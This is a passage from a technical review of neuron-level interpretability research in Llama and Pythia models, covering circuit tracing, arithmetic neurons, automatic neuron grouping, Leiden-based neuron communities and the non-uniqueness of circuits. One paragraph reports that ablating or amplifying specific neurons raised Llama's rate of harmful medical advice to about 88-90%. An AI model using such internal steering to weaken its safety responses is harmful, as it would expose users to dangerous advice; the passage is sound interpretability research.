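Ranking neurons doesn't show how they affect each other, so Arora and colleagues also apply the same rules between pairs of neurons. They scale each connection, or edge, by the later neuron's contribution to the output. If an earlier neuron supplies 1 of a later neuron's activation of 4, and the later neuron contributes 2 to the output, the edge accounts for 0.5 of that 2. They obtained the best circuits by blocking gradients through the MLP layers in between, so that each edge represents only a direct effect.

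They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which form about 500,000 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2). The paper reports that about 100,000 edges brought faithfulness above 80% and describes these as 10% of the candidates. But 100,000 is 20% of 500,000, so either the circuit had closer to 50,000 edges or it kept 20% of the candidates. If all 1,000 neurons stayed in the circuit, each had between 100 and 200 connections on average. A person may be able to go through a few hundred neurons by hand, but can't follow a wiring diagram that dense.

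Finding edges also takes more computing than finding neurons, because it requires further gradient calculations from the neurons inside the circuit. Arora and colleagues say that their program runs these calculations one after another, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had traced these two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 similar questions.

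They traced from the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it. They left out 12 neurons that turned up on every dataset and at many positions, and so seemed to carry nothing specific to the task. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers then read automatically written descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful ones, which they sorted into six groups:

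| Group | Neurons | Examples from their descriptions | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English and other languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | The word "state"; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Phrases about capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", in one case | Yes |

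Steering here means multiplying the activations of a whole group by one number between −4 and 4. According to Arora and colleagues, the resulting changes matched the role they had assigned to each group. When the Texas neurons were suppressed, for example, the model still answered with a state capital, but that of a different state. The "state" group may have no effect because other neurons do the same job, or because its neurons respond to the word without affecting the answer. Steering the group alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

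The groups match the categories of Lindsey and colleagues, which is striking because the model and units are different. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who knew those categories chose 23 neurons by their descriptions and set aside the other 234. Steering shows that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but not that they are enough to produce it. Multipliers of up to four, in either direction, can also push activations well outside their usual range.

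The evidence is stronger for one neuron, L23/N8079 in layer 23, which has the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Its description mentions the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice the normal value on all 50 questions. Changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them, for example from Austin to Texas. This is about as direct as evidence for one neuron's role gets, because the multipliers were moderate and the effect held over a whole dataset.

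### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Arithmetic is a more complete case. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 additions of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the sum. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron that distinguished sums ending in that digit from other sums in at least 90% of random pairs containing one of each. As a check, they looked for neurons that track remainders after dividing by 3 or 7, since those remainders are of no use in base 10, and found none.

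In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) narrowed addition in Llama-3.1-8B down to 28 neurons in layer 18. They first located where the model adds, using distributed alignment search. This method trains a small set of directions in the residual stream until copying only those directions from one prompt into another changes the answer in a predicted way. If the directions hold the starting month, copying them from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give "December" instead of "June". Just before the MLP of layer 18, this worked over 95% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and directions that hold the answer appeared. The addition therefore seems to take place in that layer.

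Next, they looked for neurons that write to the answer's directions. For a neuron with output weights **d**, they computed

ω = ‖R**d**‖ / ‖**d**‖,

where R projects a vector onto those directions. If **d** has length 5 and the part of it along the directions has length 3, ω is 0.6. For addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%. Setting every other neuron in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%.

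The model uses the same neurons for dates and times. When asked what month comes six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February. Of the 28 neurons, 16 passed the threshold for months and 15 for weekdays. When the researchers copied the answer directions from a month question into an ordinary addition, the model gave the sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never gave a month.

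The 28 neurons fall into groups that repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group represents the sum as a position on a clock with that many hours. For 18 + 4 = 22, the 20-hour clock points to 2, which leaves 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82 as possible sums below 100. The 50-hour clock points to 22, which leaves 22 and 72, so only 22 fits both clocks. The groups with shorter periods rule out numbers close to the answer.

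Each neuron in a group adds an arrow to the clock face. The neuron's output weights set the arrow's direction, its activation sets the length, and the sum of the arrows points to the answer. A researcher can therefore state what each neuron contributes to a given addition problem, as well as what the group does. The two neurons with period 2 are the simplest example. One fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, the other has its effect when two even numbers make an even sum, and they push in opposite directions. Setting only these two neurons to zero moved probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

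Of the work on ordinary language models, this comes closest to naming a group of neurons, explaining how they combine and attributing a share of the result to each one. It covers one layer, one position and one model. When only the 28 neurons were left on, most of the errors occurred on sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods. They did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

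The search also required training a separate set of directions for each task, layer and quantity. Shilov and colleagues tested whether a plain gradient score would have found the same neurons. With 256 prompts per task, the 40 highest-scoring neurons included 17 of the 28 that the search had found for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Gradients therefore give a good list of candidates with very little computation, but they miss 11 of the 28 neurons for addition, the central task.

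*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons separately for symbolic sums, code and word problems. The three lists overlapped most at roughly 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less as they grew longer, which suggests that the top-ranked neurons are common to all three formats and the rest are more specialised.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the part of the Texas study that people had done by hand. It traces the neurons with relevance patching, then builds two profiles of each neuron on each prompt. The first records how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the second records how much the neuron contributed to each of the leading candidate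 answers.

The system groups two neurons if they are similar in both profiles. It combines the two similarities using their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. The system counts a negative similarity as zero, so it rarely groups neurons that push the answer in opposite directions. A language model then writes descriptions of each group, and the system scores each description by how well a model can predict the profile from it.

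For eight groups of neurons that people had assembled for the Texas question, the automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.77 on average, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's descriptions. For descriptions of a group's effects on the output, the system scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison is tilted toward the system because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one with the highest score.

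The system then sorted the neurons from all 50 questions into 64 groups without human help. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When a group labelled as the first word of a capital city was set to zero, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. When the "Dallas Texas" group was set to zero, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect on the top answers when removed alone. These tests are cleaner than the hand-made ones because nobody chose the neurons by their labels or picked a multiplier for each group.

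Arora and colleagues also used the system on a behaviour that no one had traced before. A prompt about leftover pills from a user in a hurry led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice in 28% of replies. Setting 13 neurons that respond to "pills" to zero raised the rate to 88%, which suggests that they normally steer the model towards a safe reply. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised the rate to 90%, and setting them to zero lowered it to 12%. Turning off the "pills" neurons also did some more general damage, making 21% of replies incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

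ADAG reduces human labour, but a person still chooses the number of groups, 64 for capitals and 20 for pills. The system averages the profiles in a group before describing them, so a description may not fit every neuron in its group. It also relies on models that others trained to explain and simulate neurons. The hand-made Texas study depended on similar preparation. An earlier project had chosen the best of 20 candidate descriptions for each of 459,000 neurons, over nine million candidates in total. Tracing neurons requires no trained dictionary, but interpreting them still takes a lot of preparation, which every later study of the same model can reuse.

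### Are polysemantic neurons a serious obstacle?

The usual objection to using neurons as the unit of analysis is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues likewise warn that superposition can undermine explanations of single neurons, and they consider learned dictionaries a promising alternative.

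A small circuit can still contain neurons that are hard to interpret, because faithfulness and completeness measure whether a set of neurons performs the task, not whether each neuron has a clear meaning. In the agreement circuit, for example, the highest-scoring neuron at the last word activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another activates negatively on English plural subjects and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verb forms for "can".

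Mixed meanings are less of a problem within a narrow task, however. One neuron in the addition circuit separates sums ending in 7 from other sums almost perfectly, but its automatic description is about years ending in 7 in texts on US presidents and history. When the inputs are all additions, the neuron has only one role, so its score is easy to interpret. It arguably even has a single meaning, a number ending in 7, which the description missed. Anyone who wants to edit the neuron permanently, or explain it on all text, has to account for its other uses too.

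Learned features may also be more like neurons than their advocates suppose. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined three openly available transcoders and found that most of the features that write to the addition directions closely match single neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified. Removing those features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had strong effects. The match may be weaker on other tasks, since addition has a precise structure and was already known to depend on few neurons.

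The comparison on subject–verb agreement used only published SAEs, and better dictionaries of learned features might give smaller or clearer circuits. Arora and colleagues argue that SAEs rest on unproven assumptions about the shape and frequency of features, while using a model's own neurons leaves no reconstruction error. They also point out that Ameisen and colleagues never ran their tracing method with neurons in place of the cross-layer transcoder, though their own agreement test did not include a cross-layer transcoder either. A direct comparison would trace the same prompts in the same model with both neurons and a cross-layer transcoder, and ask people to predict the effect of each intervention from the resulting graphs.

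## Finding neuron groups without choosing a task first, 2026

The searches that found neuron circuits for verb agreement, state capitals and addition each started from a task that researchers had picked, so they could only find mechanisms that someone had thought to look for. In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a search that doesn't start from a task. They recorded which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B mattered on each of ten million prompts, looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together, and then worked out what each group does. They call these groups neuron communities.

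### Scoring neurons on ten million prompts

For each prompt *x*, the program takes the token ŷ that the model considers most likely to come next. It then scores every MLP neuron at the last token position by

scoreⱼ = |hⱼ · ∂ log p(ŷ | x) / ∂hⱼ|,

where hⱼ is the neuron's activation. If the activation is 2 and the slope is 0.3, the score is 0.6, which means that setting the neuron to zero would change the log probability of ŷ by roughly 0.6. This is attribution patching with zero in place of the activation from an altered prompt. It needs no altered prompt and no right answer, because the target is whatever the model itself predicts, so the same procedure works on any text.

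The score uses an absolute value, so it doesn't distinguish neurons that raise the prediction from neurons that lower it. ADAG, which Arora and colleagues built to group neurons within a chosen task, usually separates the two kinds. In their test on state capitals, ablating a group that suppressed southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%.

For each prompt, the program keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer, at most 160 of the model's 459,000. Ranking neurons within each layer helps keep redundant ones. A neuron that others can replace tends to have a small gradient, but the program still keeps it if fewer than five neurons in its layer score higher. Shilov and colleagues had confirmed that the score recovers many of the 28 neurons already known to perform addition.

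The ten million prompts include about 470,000 that the researchers added to target particular behaviours. These cover source code, quiz questions, passages from famous texts, switches between languages, and grammar in French, German, Spanish and Russian. The choice of text affected what the search could find, even though nobody chose a task for it.

### Correcting for popular neurons

Two neurons may often appear on the same lists simply because both appear on a great many lists. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues use a z-score, which measures how far the number of shared prompts exceeds what chance would produce. They do not print a formula for it. A standard version is

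z = (nᵢⱼ − N pᵢ pⱼ) / √(N pᵢ pⱼ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)),

where N is the number of prompts, pᵢ is the share of prompts on which neuron *i* makes the list, and nᵢⱼ is the number on which both neurons do. The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

In an example with invented numbers, neuron A is on the list for 20,000 out of ten million prompts, neuron B for 50,000, and neuron P, which is listed much more often, for two million.

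| Pair | Prompts expected by chance | Prompts observed | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 2,600 | about 250 |
| A and P | 4,000 | 4,200 | about 3.5 |

A shares more prompts with P than with B, but nearly all of its overlap with P would be expected by chance. A and B appear together 26 times as often as expected, so A is much more strongly linked to B.

The z-score from this formula is almost exactly √N times the correlation between the two neurons' appearances. Over ten million prompts, two neurons that never appeared without each other would therefore score about 3,160.

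### Dividing the graph into communities

The z-scores become the weights of links between neurons. A strong link means only that two neurons tend to matter on the same prompts, whereas an edge in a circuit represents a signal passing from one unit to another.

To find groups of strongly linked neurons, Shilov and colleagues use the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck introduced in *From Louvain to Leiden* (2019). The algorithm searches for the division of a graph that scores highest on a chosen measure of quality. One such measure, the Constant Potts Model, is

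H = Σ_c [e_c − γ · n_c(n_c − 1)/2],

where e_c is the total weight of the links inside community *c* and n_c is the number of neurons in it. The resolution γ works as a price for each pair of neurons in the same community, so a community is worth forming only if its average link is stronger than γ.

Suppose the links among three neurons are 300 between A and B, 280 between A and C, and 50 between B and C. At a γ of 256, grouping all three scores 630 − 768 = −138, while grouping only A and B scores 300 − 256 = 44, so the algorithm leaves C out. At a γ of 128, the trio scores 630 − 384 = 246 and the pair scores 300 − 128 = 172, so C joins. A higher resolution (γ) gives smaller, tighter communities.

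Trying every division of a large graph is impossible, so Leiden builds one up in three phases:

1. **Local moving.** Each neuron starts in its own community. The algorithm moves neurons one at a time to whichever community raises the quality most, until no move helps.
2. **Refinement.** Within each community, the algorithm starts again from single neurons and merges those that are well connected. A community may split into several parts.
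3. **Aggregation.** Each part becomes a single node in a smaller graph, and the algorithm repeats the process on that graph.

Leiden's refinement phase corrects a fault in an older algorithm, Louvain. In tests by Traag and colleagues, up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% consisted of separate pieces. In a graph of neurons, such a community could combine two sets that never matter on the same prompts. Leiden guarantees that each community is connected in the graph, though its members may still have no direct influence on one another in the model.

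Shilov and colleagues ran Leiden at resolutions of 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 and pooled the results. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons, counted across all layers.

### Three causal tests

Neurons that matter on the same prompts do not necessarily work together. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) gives an example using attention heads rather than neurons. The study grouped heads by their activity on the same inputs and then ablated each group. In dense models, this did significantly more damage than ablating random heads. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, the groups found on natural text failed this test. Sorting the inputs by their route through the network produced a group that passed a careful statistical check, but ablating it improved the model's predictions.

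Shilov and colleagues therefore test each community by intervening on it, using prompts they did not use to build the graph. They measure the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, as ACDC does. The divergence is zero when the predictions don't change. If the full model is almost certain of one token, the divergence is about −ln *q*, where *q* is that token's probability after the intervention. A divergence of 0.2 then means that the probability has fallen to about 82%, and 0.7 means about 50%.

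The researchers choose a set of layers and apply three interventions to the MLP neurons there, at the last position of the prompt. In two of the interventions, they also keep a few neurons they call "always on".

| Test | Neurons ablated in the chosen layers | Divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | Only the community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
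| Layer necessity | Everything except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

A community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests in the same layers. The layer necessity test excludes communities that only cancel other neurons' errors. For example, suppose neuron Q pushes the model towards a wrong token, and neuron P detects and cancels Q's signal. Removing P alone damages the prediction, so P passes the community necessity test. Keeping P and removing Q does no harm, so P also passes the sufficiency test. But removing both does no harm either, which shows that the prediction never needed P's contribution. The layer necessity test also excludes cases where the always-on neurons are enough by themselves.

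### Six neurons for the word after "an"

In English, the word after "an" almost always starts with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues found a community of six neurons in six layers that makes Llama-3.1-8B follow this rule. When they ablated the six, the median divergence was 4.99. It was 0.053 when they kept those six plus four always-on neurons and ablated the roughly 86,000 other MLP neurons in those layers.

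Suppose the full model is certain that a vowel word comes next, and the intervention changes the total probability of vowel words but not their relative proportions. A divergence of 4.99 would then mean vowel words keep less than 1% of the probability, while 0.053 would mean they keep about 95%.

The necessity result also shows that the rest of the model does not compensate for losing the six neurons. The prediction collapsed when the researchers removed them, even though all the other neurons were still running. Any redundancy must therefore be among the six.

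### What each of the six contributes

Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts that the community explains. For each of the community's 64 subsets, they ablated everything in the six layers except that subset and the always-on neurons, then measured the mean divergence across the prompts. They write neuron 11,888 in layer 14 as L14:11888.

| Members left running | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
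| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| Only L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| Only L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| Only L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one neuron makes almost no difference, as in the toy case, where either of two neurons can compensate for the loss of the other. But removing three of them raises the divergence to 2.20.

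L14:11888 is the strongest neuron in the community. Running alone, it lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, which is most of the community's effect. When the other five are already running, adding it lowers the divergence by at most 0.01. How much this neuron contributes therefore depends on which of the others are running.

L5:3846 is the best partner for L14:11888, and the two together do almost as well as all six neurons. Other partners also work, since four of the five pairs that include L14:11888 have a divergence below 0.5. A small group can also do well without L14:11888, and which neurons are in the group can matter more than how many. L5:3846 and L12:14182 alone have a divergence of about 0.2, which is better than the 0.65 for L12:14182 with the three remaining neurons.

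Shilov and colleagues describe this arrangement as redundant voting. Each neuron pushes towards the same outcome with a different strength, and several combinations are strong enough to produce it. Their 64 measurements are also enough to calculate each neuron's Shapley value on these prompts. The six values would add up to 4.50, the difference between the divergence with none of the neurons and with all of them. The paper does not calculate them, but the measurements across all subsets already show which neurons can replace which.

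In other communities, removing a single neuron does more damage. One community of seven neurons, in four of the layers from 23 to 27, copies words from earlier in the prompt. Removing L23:6134 alone raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of the copied token, a divergence that large would mean the token's probability had fallen below 0.1%. The other six neurons can't compensate for the removal. A test that removed one neuron at a time would have found L23:6134 but missed all six neurons in the "an" community.

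The researchers also tested all 512 subsets of each of two nine-neuron communities, one for the plural ending "-s" and one for choosing between "there is" and "there are". Testing every subset is practical only for small communities, since one with 128 neurons has about 10³⁸ subsets.

### How much the communities cover

Shilov and colleagues ran the three tests on about 8.9 million held-out prompts to find out how common such communities are. For each row in the table, a single community had to pass in at least the stated number of layers.

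| Largest community allowed | Layers explained | Share of held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

Coverage drops only slightly from one layer to four, so most of these communities account for several layers at once. Limiting communities to 16 neurons instead of 128 keeps about two-thirds of the one-layer coverage, so many of the explanations are very small. But on about 90% of prompts, no community passed the tests in any layer. "Explained" also has a narrow meaning here, because even when a community accounts for exactly 12 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the MLP neurons in the other 20 still run normally, as do all the attention heads.

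Coverage depends on the resolution. The best single value, 256, covers 5.7% of prompts, and the six selected values together cover 10.3%. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 resolutions, from 0.25 to 2,048, but the other eight would have added less than 0.1 percentage points. They first selected the six using the same prompts they used to measure coverage, which could have inflated the result. Repeating the selection with only the prompts used to build the graph gave the same six. Coverage was nearly identical on the two sets of prompts, at 10.2% and 10.3%, so the communities are not specific to the text used to find them.

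### Shuffled groups and simpler scores

With thousands of communities to try, some would pass the tests on some prompts by luck. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues ran a separate comparison, building communities from one million prompts and testing them on about 852,000. They took the communities that explained at least one prompt and shuffled neurons between them within each layer. This changed which neurons were grouped together, but kept the number of neurons each community had in each layer and how often each neuron appeared.

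The same comparison covered eight ways of scoring neurons. The shares below are for the first 10,000 communities, added in order of how many new prompts each explains.

| How the program scored neurons | Share of prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction (the main method) | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
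| Activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Main method, with neurons shuffled between communities | 2.91% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

The real communities explain more than three times as many prompts as the shuffled ones, so it matters which neurons are grouped together. The shuffled communities' 2.91% is still too large to ignore. A shuffled community can presumably pass when it happens to include a neuron as critical as L23:6134, even if its other members are irrelevant. Some of the real communities' coverage may also come from one or two strong neurons, in which case calling the whole community a functional unit would overstate the result.

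Scores based on activity alone did slightly worse than shuffling. A neuron may fire strongly for reasons that have little to do with the next token, and the gradient helps remove such neurons. In the attention-head study, groups based on activity alone passed the ablation test in dense models. The two studies' units and standards for passing differ too much for a direct comparison, but recording activations alone appears to be a poor shortcut for neurons.

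### What the communities do

At a resolution of 256, there were 5,281 communities that each explained at least ten held-out prompts. For each community, Shilov and colleagues gave a language model up to 100 of these prompts, with the predictions before and after removal, and asked it to label the community's function with one of 22 specific labels or mark it as unclear. They then combined the labels into eight classes.

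| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Over 60% of the communities either complete phrases or suppress tokens. A typical phrase community completes "make" with "up". A suppression community keeps the model from predicting one particular word, such as "fraction", and removing it makes the model predict that word in unrelated contexts. Such a community can be necessary and sufficient on a prompt that has nothing to do with fractions, even though it doesn't help the model choose the right word. A researcher learns little from it about how the model reached a particular answer.

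About 150 grammar communities account for 15.3% of the explained prompts, because rules such as the one for "an" apply constantly. Topic communities, which promote vocabulary from areas like football or abstract algebra, are about three times as numerous but cover only 3% of the explained prompts. Retrieval and computation, which includes factual recall, copying and arithmetic, covers 2.9%. That is roughly 0.3% of all held-out prompts if the same shares hold across every resolution. Most earlier circuit research concentrated on these retrieval and computation behaviours.

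The classes also tend to occur at different depths. Communities that complete words from their fragments are most common in the first layer. Grammar communities are concentrated from layer 18 onwards, and token suppression communities in the last layers. Retrieval and computation communities peak between layers 17 and 22, which include the layer with the known addition neurons.

Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be wrong or too broad. They had reviewed 1,378 communities by hand, and they told the language model in its instructions how rare two of the vaguer labels should be, so the low shares for those labels are not entirely independent findings. The coverage figures are much firmer evidence because they don't depend on the labels.

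### What the search costs

Scoring the neurons on ten million prompts takes ten million forward passes and ten million backward passes. Patching each neuron separately on the same prompts would take about 4.6 × 10¹² forward passes.

Shilov and colleagues report no GPU-hours, but they can be roughly estimated. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and a backward pass that calculates gradients only for activations takes about the same. If prompts are 100 tokens long and the model has eight billion weights, the search would take about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a little under 23 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Prompts of 1,000 tokens would take roughly ten times as long. Either figure is modest for a search that covers every MLP neuron and produces thousands of candidate groups, and the method needs no trained dictionary.

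Building the graph requires no further runs of the model. If the program uses all 32 layers, each prompt contributes 160 neurons, which form about 12,700 pairs, and the program only has to count them. Testing every pair of neurons in this model by patching would take roughly 10¹¹ runs. Counting avoids those runs but gives much weaker information about each pair.

The causal tests probably take more computing than the scoring. Testing one community on one prompt in one set of layers takes three forward passes beyond the normal run. Doing this for all 8.9 million held-out prompts would take about 27 million passes, and the researchers tested many communities and several sets of layers. The exhaustive subset tests on the four small communities add only about 122,000 passes, since they cover 1,216 subsets on 100 prompts each.

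### What the method can miss

The search scores and ablates neurons only at the last position of a prompt. In "2+5=", some neurons might process the numbers where they appear, while others add them at the equals sign. The search could find only the neurons at the equals sign. It can't find all of a mechanism that spans several positions, and much of what a model does with a long text probably involves such mechanisms.

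Leiden also assigns every neuron to exactly one community at each resolution. A neuron that serves two mechanisms is grouped with only one of them, or causes two unrelated groups to merge. This is a serious restriction because many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. Pooling six resolutions helps somewhat, since a neuron can belong to a different community at each one. Shilov and colleagues suggest allowing communities to overlap in future versions.

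The results depend on the text used to build the graph, and the 10.3% figure would be different on another mixture. If a behaviour is rare in the ten million prompts, its neurons may never form strong links. The search can also miss a community because the gradient score fails to identify its members or because Leiden divides them badly. Shilov and colleagues therefore do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour depends on small groups of neurons.

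The researchers speculate that training dedicates neurons to computations that are frequent and need exact answers, such as agreement or closing a bracket, because this reduces interference from other functions. The list of behaviours fits this idea, but it would look much the same if the search found frequent behaviours more easily. The researchers have not run an experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

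A community is only a list of neurons and doesn't show how they interact. Some communities may be circuits in which one neuron's output feeds the next, while in others the neurons may just push in the same direction at different layers. The subset tests on the "an" community suggest the second arrangement, since many combinations of its six neurons work. Confirming that would require tracing the connections between them, at most 15 pairs.

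## Whether the group found is the one the model uses, 2025–2026

A group of neurons can pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency without being the only group that does. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for the word after "an" passed both tests, yet several smaller combinations of them work almost as well, an arrangement the researchers call redundant voting. In a hypothetical network, neurons A, B and C each output 1, and the network gives the right answer if their sum is at least 2. A and B are sufficient because together they give the right answer, and necessary because removing both leaves a sum of 1. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. A search could therefore report any one of these pairs, even though the network uses all three neurons.

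### Eighty-five perfect circuits in one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the circuits that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to try every candidate. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, to compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

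Next they looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, dividing each neuron's activations into a high range and a low range. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the dividing line falls between 0 and 1, and AND if it falls between 1 and 2. A reading is valid if the value of each gate follows from the values of the gates that feed it. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

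Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit also failed to produce a unique answer. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each algorithm, the researchers looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate results. They copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching neurons to gates.

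The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, up to about four gates. A language model is much larger than these networks but also learns many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

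These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. The circuits don't have to be minimal, so a perfect circuit plus one harmless connection counts as a second circuit. The search also tested only whether a circuit was sufficient, and either half of an OR gate passes that test on its own. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, it only needs to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Researchers who want a single explanation could adopt stricter criteria, such as a causal justification for every part the explanation leaves out, or ask for agreement between several kinds of test.

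Whether a search has found the right group of neurons depends on what is claimed about the group. To suppress a behaviour, it is enough to find a group whose removal suppresses it, and several groups may qualify. Calling a set of neurons "the" group for a concept also implies that the neurons outside it don't do the same job, and a perfect score for the set alone doesn't support that.

### Different circuits, the same computation

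In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in real language models, the five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a copying task in which a prompt contains five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the sixth. They made separate sets of prompts from rare words, common words and two levels in between, plus a mixed set that follows the words' natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each set with each model, using fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits of attention heads and MLP layers.

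Circuits from different frequency levels looked different, but in the largest model most of the difference came from repeating the search on new words. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges across both. In that model, circuits from different levels had an average overlap of 0.366, and circuits from the same level had an overlap of only 0.385.

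To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers added the edges found in only one set's circuits to the edges common to all five sets, then measured the gain in accuracy on each set. If the extra edges were specific to rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. The average gain on the other sets, as a percentage of the gain on the edges' own set, ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest.

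The edges common to all five sets recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges shared by most of the sets recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This gap would be expected if parts of the model can replace one another, so that different searches keep different parts. The intersection then loses every edge that any one search replaced, while a majority vote keeps most of them.

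Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange tests, which take internal activations from a run on one kind of prompt, such as one made of rare words, and insert them into a run on another kind. If the model used different computations for the two kinds, the inserted activations should disrupt the model's copying. The researchers report that the representations were interchangeable across word frequency levels.

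They conclude that the search draws from a set of equivalent subgraphs rather than recovering a unique mechanism. A control experiment makes this more convincing. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

The equivalence is only approximate, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits found with more common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits again transferred broadly, but the asymmetry was mostly reversed. The study didn't look inside components, so it could not show whether rare and common words use different neurons in the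 same MLP layer.

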